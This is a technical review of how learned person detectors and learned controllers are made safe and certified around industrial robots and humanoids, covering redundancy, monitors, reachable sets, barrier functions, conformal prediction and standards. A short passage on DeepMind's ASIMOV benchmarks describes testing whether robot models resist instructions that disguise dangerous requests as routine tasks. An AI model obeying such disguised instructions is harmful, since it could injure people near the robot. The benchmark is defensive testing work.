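The correlation between two detectors' failures is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations above 0.7. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. If two detectors each miss 1% of people and their failures have a correlation of 0.6, about 0.6% of people would be missed by both, compared with 0.01% if the failures were independent.

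A special training method could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Redundancy doesn't avoid the long test either. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Their networks and images were very small, so the exact correlations may not apply to factory cameras.

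*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) found a larger gain with object detectors in a driving simulator. A single detector made errors, including false alarms, on 19.4% of objects on average. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on the same object for only 4.4% of objects. Five detectors with independent errors and the same 19.4% error rate would all have been wrong on about 0.03%, so the five networks were much better than one but far from independent. Running one network on five cameras, placed up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, reduced the shared errors only to 9.7%.

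The design of the networks mattered here. Two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of unlike designs. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, changing the design made almost no difference, perhaps because their alternative network had just one extra layer. Nagao and Machida also point out that no voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. Stopping whenever any one detector raises an alarm gives the fewest misses, but it also means stopping for every detector's false alarms.

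Sensors that work by different physics should fail together less often than similar cameras, but a single cause can still affect them all. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, laser scanners and radars into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Steam could blind all the cameras in a hall at once, and a timing error could make accurate measurements from two sensors disagree about where a person is. Combining sensors can also hide the fact that one is failing, because the system keeps working. The factory may not notice that it has lost its backup until the next sensor fails.

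Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built a system that uses redundant AI methods to find people and their joints. They report that it reliably detected people and stopped robots before a collision in a realistic trial. The trial shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it meets a strict performance level.

### Monitors that slow the robot down

A monitor estimates whether the current input resembles the data the network learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends watching for sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and for slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. The system can respond by calling an operator or continuing with reduced performance.

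For a robot arm, reduced performance usually means a lower speed. In separation monitoring, a slower robot needs less distance from people, but this helps only if the person's position is known. When the monitor signals that the detector is unreliable, that position may be unknown. The robot must then either stop or move slowly enough for contact to be harmless.

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe a reduced-speed mode in a final draft of ISO 10218-2, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. They object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the rule suits only blunt shapes. In the earlier example of a forearm pinned to a table, the stricter calculation allowed only 0.19 metres per second.

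The response also has to come in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a deadline for each response, and warns that monitors themselves can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or gaps in coverage. The deadlines can be very short. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a network estimates from 3D measurements whether the space around a workstation is occupied. The robot stops if something is in the inner zone and slows to 70% of its normal speed if something is only in the outer zone. The outer zone extends 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses it in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The system worked in a factory, but the paper describes it as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system.

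A more basic problem is that an image can look familiar and still hide a person. A worker behind a large box may look like a box in the camera image, and the training images may contain thousands of boxes. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images can therefore miss wrong predictions. In the camera system that Thumm and colleagues tested in 2026, the image monitor separated ordinary input from a dataset of tiger pictures almost perfectly, but in the main test, monitoring removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions.

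False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. The 2026 system needs 50 usable poses in a row to predict a movement. If its monitor rejected 5% of images at random, 92% of 50-image sequences would contain at least one rejection. The system therefore replaces a rejected pose with one from its last accepted prediction, and accepts a new prediction after three good images. This reduced interruptions by 24% compared with waiting for 50 good images, but the statistical guarantee does not cover the substituted poses.

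### Reachable sets

Some controllers can prove that the robot will stop before it touches a person, whatever the person does within stated limits. The 2024 paper by Thumm and colleagues presents one called SARA shield. It relies on reachable sets, which contain every position that the robot or the person could reach in a given time.

In each control cycle, the controller takes the next small movement the robot is supposed to make and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings it to a complete stop. It then calculates the space O_r that the robot could occupy during the movement and the braking, and the space O_h that the person could occupy in the same period. The robot may make the movement only if the two do not overlap:

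$$O_h \cap O_r = \varnothing$$

If they do overlap, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that the controller approved in the previous cycle. The robot starts from a standstill and always has an approved way to stop, so each safe cycle is followed by another safe one.

For a hand, O_h can be a sphere. Suppose the measured position may be wrong by δ and late by Δ, and the hand moves no faster than v. After time t, its sphere has the radius

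$$r(t) = \delta + v\,(\Delta + t)$$

The radius is 85 centimetres if the error is 5 centimetres, the delay is 0.1 seconds, the speed is 2 metres per second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The robot can keep moving past the person as long as its path stays outside that radius. Thumm and colleagues write that such controllers can keep a robot working when a person is only about 20 centimetres away. SARA shield also allows contact if the robot's energy is low enough, with a stricter limit where the robot could trap the person against something.

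The proof assumes that the system can measure the person's pose with limited error and delay. In the 2024 experiments, a motion-tracking system measured the pose. If a learned detector misses someone, the controller calculates no space for them, so O_h is empty and overlaps with nothing. Every movement then passes the check, and the robot can hit the person even though the mathematics is correct.

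A designer could reverse the default and treat every part of the floor as occupied until a sensor shows that it is empty. A laser scanner can show this, but a learned detector's report of no person does not.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function reduces the safety of the situation to one number, h, which must not fall below zero. Parma and colleagues define it as

$$h = d_{\min} - C$$

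Here d_min is the smallest distance the controller predicts between the robot and the person if the robot brakes as hard as assumed, and C is a margin of 25 centimetres. The controller may choose only commands u that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

where x is the current state of the robot and the person, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant. The inequality lets the robot use up its spare distance, but more and more slowly as less remains. With γ = 9.65 per second, as in one of Parma and colleagues' controllers, h may fall by 97 centimetres per second when 10 centimetres are left and by about 10 centimetres per second when 1 centimetre is left. At zero it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so an h that starts above zero stays there.

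The controller solves this problem 500 times a second to find the permitted joint accelerations that stay closest to the planned movement. The swerving version described earlier reached only 63% of the points on its programmed path. A second version, which had to stay near the path, reached 93% of them and still completed 789 laps, compared with 994.

A permitted command does not always exist. In a test with a real arm, h fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm kept moving towards them for short periods because its motors could not reverse it fast enough. The software also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and repeated its previous command. The test shows that safety is guaranteed only while the robot can accelerate as the inequality requires, although Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically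 guarantees safety". They suggest a larger margin C.

The controller also needs to know where the person is. Camera software located 18 points on the body, and a combined radar and camera sensor checked the position. The controller applies one inequality to each relevant pair of points on the robot and the person. If the software misses someone, the controller has no inequalities for that person and does not prevent the robot from hitting them.

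### Conformal prediction

Both kinds of controller need a limit on how wrong the measured position can be. A laser scanner's maker can state this limit, and engineers can derive one for a learned pose estimator from examples, using conformal prediction.

They collect n calibration cases that played no part in training and for which they know the person's true position. The score of each case is the distance between the predicted and the true position. To cover a share 1 − ε of new cases, they sort the scores and choose the one in place k:

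$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil, \qquad P(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

With 999 cases and a target of 99%, the limit is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 22 centimetres, a sphere of that radius around a new prediction has at least a 99% chance of containing the true position. This is because, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, and 990 of those places fall within the limit. The guarantee holds for any kind of network.

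The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual predictors miss their target even when the average meets it. With 999 cases, the true coverage would be below 99% for about 46% of calibration sets. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee that applies to the set actually collected. In this example, the guarantee would be at least 98.4% coverage with 95% confidence.

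Either guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so a uniform absent from the calibration set can invalidate it. People the detector misses also have no predicted position and therefore no score. If engineers leave them out, the guarantee applies only to people the detector has found. Counting each miss as an infinite error would include them, but if the detector missed more than 1% of people in the calibration set, the limit for 99% coverage would be infinite.

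Even with valid coverage of 99%, a system that makes ten predictions a second will fail to cover the true position in an average of 360 of its 36,000 predictions an hour. These errors tend to come in runs, as missed detections do. Most will be harmless because the robot is somewhere else, so the danger depends on where the robot and the person are as well as on the coverage.

### From coverage to failures per hour

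The 2026 system by Thumm and colleagues combines a learned detector, conformal prediction and SARA shield. A network uses two seconds of past poses to predict the positions of 13 joints at ten future moments, 40 milliseconds apart, and estimates how uncertain each predicted position is.

The conformal score is the error divided by this estimated uncertainty. The spheres are therefore small when the estimated uncertainty is low and grow when it is high, for instance when something hides an arm. SARA shield joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, adds the thickness of the body, and uses the result as O_h.

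Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements. They trained the prediction network on five people, calibrated the spheres on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested them on a seventh person. The target was 99.99% coverage for each joint at each time step, but the test result was 99.984%, or 1.6 misses in 10,000 where the target allowed one. A plausible reason is that the test person moved differently from the person used for calibration, and the guarantee does not cover such differences.

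The table compares four ways of drawing the space around a person. For each one, it gives the typical size of that space, the number of dangerous contacts in 265 billion simulated placements, and the resulting upper bound on the dangerous failure rate.

| Method | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Contacts | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume movement at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
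| Conformal, separate limits for each joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one limit for all | 0.413 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Without calibration, the bound is about 17,000 times higher than the main method's. The main method's typical volume is 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case assumption's, which would let a robot work much closer to people, but its bound is about six times higher.

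The bound is so sensitive because of how coverage translates into failures per hour. At the 1.3% failure share and 900,000 checks an hour given earlier, at least one joint is outside its sphere in up to 11,700 checks an hour. The bound is still below one failure in a million hours because, in the simulation, at most about one failed check in 12 billion led to a dangerous contact. Almost all the safety in this estimate therefore comes from placing the simulated person at random within 10 metres of the robot.

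The system assumes that exactly one person is always present, so it treats an image without a person as unfamiliar input rather than as an empty floor. Its stored predictions then last for at most 0.4 seconds. This partly solves the problem of the empty set, but the assumption would keep the robot from working normally when nobody is there, and it leaves a second person unprotected.

Speed is another practical limit. On a powerful desktop computer, the system took a median of 66 milliseconds per prediction, but a new image arrived every 40 milliseconds. The two monitors accounted for 45 of the 66 milliseconds. When a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, the monitors' delay adds about 12 centimetres to the distance needed between person and robot. In trials with a real arm and a single depth camera, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach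 it.

### Guarantees and their conditions

| Design | What it guarantees | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detector can add stops to a scanner | At least as much protection as the scanner alone | The detector cannot block the scanner, the scanner's field stays the same size, and stopping is safe |
| Detector can cancel the scanner's stops | No more protection than the detector itself gives | Wrong cancellations stay within the limit for the required performance level |
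| Learned detector with motion detection | A stop for anyone the network recognises or who visibly moves | The system does not attribute a person's movement to a cart, and does not restart merely because the movement ends |
| Several sensors or networks | A joint miss rate equal to the product of the separate rates | Their failures are independent |
| Monitor that forces a slower speed | Protection from errors on input the monitor flags | The monitor reacts in time, and contact at the slower speed is harmless |
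| Reachable sets | The robot stops before it can touch the person, or touches them only within set energy limits | The system has detected the person, and their speed and the errors in measuring them stay within the assumed limits |
| Control barrier function | The predicted distance never falls below the margin | The system has detected the person, predicts their movement well enough, and the robot can accelerate as required |
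| Conformal prediction | The true position lies within the predicted region in a stated share of cases | The system has detected the person, and new cases resemble the calibration cases |

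## What if the robot's control is learned, or it cannot simply stop?

Apart from fences and force limits, every safeguard described so far works by stopping the robot. This is simple for an arm bolted to the floor. Its joints usually have brakes that springs push shut and electricity holds open, so cutting the power clamps the arm in place. This works whether the power is cut by a safety controller, a torn cable or a blackout, and holding the arm still requires no working computer. In IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, cutting the power at once is a Category 0 stop. In a Category 1 stop, the machine uses power to brake before the power is cut.

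A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 550 joules. The permissible blow to a forearm in the earlier example put about 1.1 joules into the arm. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but a hundredth of it would be about five times the energy of that blow.

Machine safety standards assume that machines are fail-passive, meaning they become harmless when they have no power. But a humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires its motors, sensors and software to keep working. Four Siemens engineers named this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from August 2026.

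Braking as hard as possible stops a robot arm in the shortest distance, but a humanoid that halts too abruptly can tip over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the humanoid generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Its stopping time therefore depends on where it is in its stride, and the designer has to plan for the longest stopping time.

### Where certification stops

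The Siemens engineers built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, which walked between two stations picking up and putting down one-inch cubes. The workspace measured 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of its edge, and a light curtain monitored the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a radio message to stop and stand. The robot could move again only after a person confirmed a reset.

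To find out how much of this they could certify, the engineers compared it with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, whose dangerous failure rates are known.

| Part of the chain | Conventional emergency stop | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stop button and safe input | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Standard parts, with a light curtain added |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Standard parts |
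| Reaction | Two switches that cut the power | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, the robot's own computer and its balance controller |
| Total | | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |

The conventional total easily meets PL e. The light curtain, the stop button, the safety controller and the radio protocol all carry over to the humanoid cell, and engineers can assess them by the usual methods. They can't certify the chain beyond the point where the message reaches the robot, because the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware and nobody has established how often its balance controller fails dangerously. The failure rates in a chain add up, so if one is unknown, the total can't be calculated, however good the other parts are.

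The robot is also the slowest part of the chain. The light curtain, controller and radio link together normally need at most 0.1 seconds, but the robot takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The study's worst case is about 1.1 seconds, which seems slightly low because it assumes a normal radio delay of 39 milliseconds, while the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers two metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace and about three times as far as in the earlier example with an arm. The robot's own steps towards the person reduce the gap further.

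To test what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller, the engineers cut the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with 12 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of falls during such stops is still 22%. The engineers left measuring the stopping distance at different speeds and the rate of needless stops to later work.

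A robot can still fall after it has stopped successfully, because its balance controller can fail while it is standing. The study has no failure rate for this and recommends physical protection against falls. It also describes a neural network that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely from its current position, so that the robot can begin stopping before it is too late. This could reduce falls, but the network's prediction is a probability learned from data, and the network has no certified failure rate.

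The distance needed between the light curtain and the humanoid depends on how long the robot takes to stop. Nobody can yet certify that stop, so the study treats the distance as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified separation. Otherwise, the partial enclosure with a light curtain across the gap is much like the cells around conventional arms. The robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the engineers left the scanner out of their safety case because they had not established its reliability. They postponed speed and separation monitoring, which would let people come closer while the robot worked, to a later project.

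Humanoids are already handling parts in factory trials. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate. The article does not mention a fence, a light curtain or how close workers came to the robot. The success rate measures completed work, and a robot can pack every part correctly and still hit someone who walks up to it.

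### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers a humanoid in a factory. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, has circulated a proposal for one. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must actively balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

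ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, but not machines that an operator steers the whole time. Like ISO 10218, it is written for workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited.

*ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the text was still a working draft in June 2025. In March 2026, a project began to adopt it as a European standard, according to the German institute DIN. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, which national members comment on before ISO prepares a version for a formal vote. The requirements can therefore still change, and a manufacturer cannot yet certify a robot to them.

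The first part covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on integrating the robot into a workplace. That part is the likely place for rules on the distance between a light curtain and a robot that might fall towards it.

### Control without a category for people

The Siemens cell followed a fixed workflow, but some newer robots choose their movements with a trained network. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, survey these models. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and puts out low-level commands for the robot's motors. In outline,

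$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell)$$

where o_t is what the cameras and joint sensors measure at time t, ℓ is the instruction, a_t is the next movement and θ stands for the network's weights. The robot makes the movement, the cameras record the result, and the network calculates the next one.

Engineers often train such a network on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. A simple measure of the error is the squared difference between the network's movement and the demonstrator's:

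$$L = \sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t,\ell) - a_t^{\text{demo}} \rVert^2$$

Neither formula contains a term for people. A person in the image may change the robot's movement, but how depends on the training examples. If nobody walked into the demonstrations, they did not directly train the network to slow down when somebody appears. It may still slow down, perhaps because of other training data, but an engineer would have to test whether it does.

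Learned control is harder to test than learned detection. A detector gives each person a score, so engineers can count misses and lower the threshold to reduce them. A vision-language-action model may not produce such a score. If it drives an arm into a worker, it may have failed to recognise the worker, misjudged the distance, or recognised the worker and moved anyway. Without looking inside the model, a tester can measure only the robot's movements.

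Some robots with learned control still use a separate model to detect people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model observes the room, talks to people and plans the steps of a task, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. The reasoning model can also detect that someone is near and call a function that stops the robot. An engineer can measure how often it does so, as with any learned detector, but testing it raises the same problems.

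Kube and colleagues judged 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and response time. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, with checks against human experts, so the scores for individual robot models are rough. The overall result is more reliable because few models were designed to meet industrial requirements, and most did well in only one or two areas.

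### A limiter outside the model, or training inside it

A factory could protect people from a learned controller by placing a limiter between the model and the motors. The model outputs a movement command, and the limiter passes it on, slows it down or replaces it with a stop. Industrial arms that comply with ISO 10218 already have part of this, since their safety functions can limit speed and position whatever software generated the command. The limiter can be simple enough to certify because it needs no information about the task. The controllers based on reachable sets and control barrier functions are more elaborate versions of the same idea.

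*LEASH* (2026) proposes a safety layer for robots directed by general-purpose AI models. Its design works with nearly any such model, which is valuable because a supplier may replace the model several times during a robot's life. Evidence that the safety layer works would still apply after each replacement, unlike evidence that a particular model is cautious.

The other approach is to train the model to avoid harm. One way is to give it a reward R for completing tasks and a cost C for unsafe events, such as collisions, and then look for the weights that earn the most reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d:

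$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The limit applies to an average over the training tasks. If training reduced dangerous contact to one in 10,000 tasks, and each task took a minute, a robot working nonstop would have 6 × 10⁻³ dangerous contacts an hour, 6,000 times the upper limit for PL d. Moving the model to new hardware also weakens the evidence. According to Parada, engineers can adapt DeepMind's smaller model to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If a hazard occurs in one situation in a thousand, 200 random examples have only an 18% chance of including it.

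Training does have one clear advantage, which is that it can deal with hazards nobody has expressed as a number.

| Hazard | Limiter outside the model | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast | Caps the speed, using measurements from the joints | Makes it less likely |
| A worker walks up to the arm | Stops the arm if a safety sensor detects the worker | May stop or avoid the worker, with no known failure rate |
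| The robot hands someone a scalding drink | Passes the movement, which is slow and gentle | Can teach the model not to do it |
| A humanoid starts to lose its balance | Cannot make it safe by cutting the power | Can improve its recovery |

The first two rows cover the hazards that injured most of the people in the accident records, and for those hazards the argument for the limiter is stronger. The third row matters more in homes and hospitals than beside a packing line, though a robot that carries blades or chemicals raises the same problem. Using both approaches makes sense, as long as the safety calculation assumes no reduction in risk from the training.

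A limiter still depends on detecting where people are. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid near people, writes its safety rules as conditions with exact numbers. One limits the robot to 30% of its speed when a person is less than a metre away, and another requires a protective stop if the camera disconnects. The depth camera is not safety-rated, but the paper claims that no rule depends on how accurately it measures. That is hard to accept for the distance rule, because if a person is 90 centimetres away and the connected camera reports 1.1 metres, neither rule takes effect.

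The limiter can refuse any command to a fixed arm and apply the brakes, but a walking humanoid needs a new command every few milliseconds to stay upright. If the limiter refuses one, the balance controller has to supply a movement that keeps the robot balanced, and the Siemens engineers found no failure rate for that controller.

### Testing whether a model understands danger

Most tests of the training approach consist of questions for a model. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark. It tests whether models recognise, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. The benchmark has three parts (*ARC*, 2026). The first contains questions about the risk and severity of injuries, using text, images and video. The second gives the model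 the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach, and tests whether it stays within them. The third uses video in which a danger develops.

The second part produced the worst result. Every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the limits in at least 30% of cases when it had to combine them with physics and images. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better. Parada calls DeepMind's July 2026 reasoning model the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby, but the announcement includes no scores.

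DeepMind has since added two benchmarks. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls involving the action model, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, 2026), tests whether a robot system resists instructions that disguise a dangerous request as a routine task.

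With that release, DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance to such instructions for a model called Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for the July reasoning model. EconoTimes points out that the company did not identify the 99.5% as a result on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The company described Argon as a simulation engine that helped to develop the new system, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the hands and arms in the Mercedes-Benz trial. The 99.5% therefore doesn't describe the model that moved the robot. It also concerns deliberate misuse, so it doesn't cover a worker who steps too close to a robot without giving it an instruction.

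#### From answers to movements

A wrong answer to a question about danger is stronger evidence about a robot's safety than a right answer. A model that cannot tell from a picture that a load is too heavy is unlikely to refuse the load because of its weight. A model that answers correctly still has to notice the danger when nobody has asked about it, choose a safe instruction and send it in time. The action model then has to carry out that instruction correctly. If each of these four steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed together about 96% of the time.

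Asking a model whether a scene is dangerous also gives it a strong hint to look for a danger, which a robot packing boxes doesn't get. The model's response time matters too, because a person walks 1.6 metres for every second it takes to answer. Interactive benchmarks come closer to the real task by checking whether a model takes precautions at the right point. But *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that the results of one of them, IS-Bench, still depend on its own list of household hazards and on its simulator.

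#### Right once and right every time

A high average score can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 recent AI models with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and arranged them in 136 groups of four close variants. For one question in each group, at least three out of four people had to answer correctly.

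Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

$$P(\text{4 of 4 right}) = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but 33% on this measure. The main measure is stricter because it requires four right answers to each of the four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

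If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The much higher figure of 85.8% suggests that the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. This resembles a person detector's persistent misses, and it means asking the model again about the same scene would often produce the same mistake.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is partly expected because 58% of the questions include an image. Extra reasoning time helped the models far less with images than with text. This is more worrying for robotics, because a robot may not be able to make up for poor perception by reasoning longer.

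The benchmark does not show that people see better than these models. Individual people answered 90.8% of their questions correctly, a lower share than the best models achieved on a single try, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues also favored questions that are difficult for models, so the models' error rates do not predict how often a model would overlook a worker. None of the questions involved moving a robot.

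Consistency matters most after a robot has stopped. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that DeepMind's July model halts when a person is close and resumes once the space is empty. While a worker spends ten minutes beside an arm, as in the earlier example, every check is another chance for the robot to restart wrongly. With one check a second and 99.9% reliability per check, the chance of a wrong restart during those ten minutes would be 45%, even if the errors were independent. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

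## How do standards bodies validate learned human detection?

An integrator who buys a laser scanner for a robot cell relies on its certificate instead of repeating the manufacturer's tests. The certificate lists what the scanner can detect and how reliable its electronics are, and the integrator uses those figures to calculate the reliability of the whole safety function. Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC write the requirements but leave product assessment to independent certifiers, such as the German TÜV companies. These certifiers have long experience with engineered detection but little with learned detection, and the main specification for AI in safety functions is still a draft.

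### How certifiers approve a conventional sensor

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair. (exida is one of the outside assessors that European law sometimes requires.) The sensor has to detect persons, body parts or hazardous objects "larger than the device's detection capability" in a protective zone and put the machine into a safe state.

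Testers confirm a sensor's detection capability by placing standard test pieces in front of a sample unit at different distances and in difficult conditions. For example, a TÜV SÜD certificate for a Pilz laser scanner lists detection capabilities of 40 and 70 millimetres and a minimum response time of 62 milliseconds.

Engineers also analyse what happens when each electronic part fails. exida gives these totals for the Sonair sensor.

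| Type of failure | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Safe | 394 |
| Dangerous, but the sensor's self-tests find it | 2,801 |
| Dangerous and undetected | 150 |

The self-tests therefore find 95% of dangerous failures, and the undetected ones determine the dangerous failure rate:

$$\frac{2801}{2801+150} \approx 95\%, \qquad \text{PFH} = 150 \times 10^{-9} = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

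That is within the range for PL d and uses 15% of the allowance, leaving 85% for the control logic and the drives.

Software doesn't wear out, so assessors examine how the manufacturer developed it. iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft software part of IEC 61508, lists the steps. The manufacturer specifies the safety requirements, designs the software, writes the code, tests each module, tests the modules together and on the hardware, and validates the result. An assessor then judges whether the process was strict enough. exida rates the Sonair sensor's "systematic capability" at 2, which means engineers may use the sensor in safety functions up to SIL 2. The certificate applies to one hardware version and one software version.

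### Where a trained network doesn't fit

Much of this process still works for a camera with a neural network. Engineers can analyse faults in the camera and the computer as they would for a scanner. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also allows the usual review of the software libraries that do the network's arithmetic. The weights, which come from training, are harder to validate.

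| Step | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Separate written requirements | Training images take the place of many requirements |
| Tracing | Each requirement leads to particular code and a test | No part of the network belongs to one requirement |
| Module tests | Engineers test each part against its own task | The layers have no separately specified tasks |
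| Modification | Engineers retest the changed part and whatever depends on it | Retraining can change the answer to any image |

Learned detection disrupts tracing more than any other part of validation. A light curtain might have to switch off its output within 20 milliseconds after something blocks a beam. A reviewer can find the hazard behind that requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. If engineers want a network to detect kneeling workers, they might add 2,000 images of them and retrain it. Retraining adjusts weights that the network also uses for every other posture, so nobody can identify the part that detects kneeling workers or test the effect of those images separately. The technical report also warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the protection against another.

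Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much. In conventional software, a line that no test has run may handle an untested case. But an ordinary image network does nearly the same arithmetic for every picture, so testing it on a single photograph can run almost all of its code.

Learned detection complicates even small updates. TÜV Italia, which certified a radar sensor for the German maker Leuze, requires the manufacturer to report minor modifications. In a neural network, new weights can change which people are detected even if the program stays the same.

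The technical report describes two ways round these problems. Engineers can analyse the trained network until people understand its behaviour, after which the existing standards would apply, but this is generally harder. Or they can judge the network indirectly by examining the data, the training and the tests. Most of the new documents use this indirect approach.

### What must a protective sensor detect?

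Some of the gaps in the standards are unrelated to neural networks. IEC 61496, the product standard for light curtains and laser scanners, covers specific technologies in typical indoor industrial conditions, and its tests represent parts of adults' bodies by shape and reflectivity. The general safety standards allow any technology, but they give too little guidance on how to determine whether a sensor will detect people in conditions such as heavy rain.

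IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification, fills this gap. IEC is turning it into a full standard, and the vote on the draft closed on 1 May 2026. The draft, in iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), covers sensors that detect people, parts of their bodies or objects associated with them, and sensors that distinguish these from other things. Learned person detectors do this, so the specification is relevant to them, though it was also written for radar and ultrasound.

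The draft requires the manufacturer to describe the classes of object the sensor detects, their physical properties and the environmental conditions in which detection remains dependable. It sets a minimum probability that the sensor's decision is correct, and it lets the sensor report its confidence in that decision. These measures are closer to how a learned detector works than a test with a rod is. But a probability is meaningful only for a stated population, so the manufacturer of a learned detector would have to say which people, clothes and postures the probability covers.

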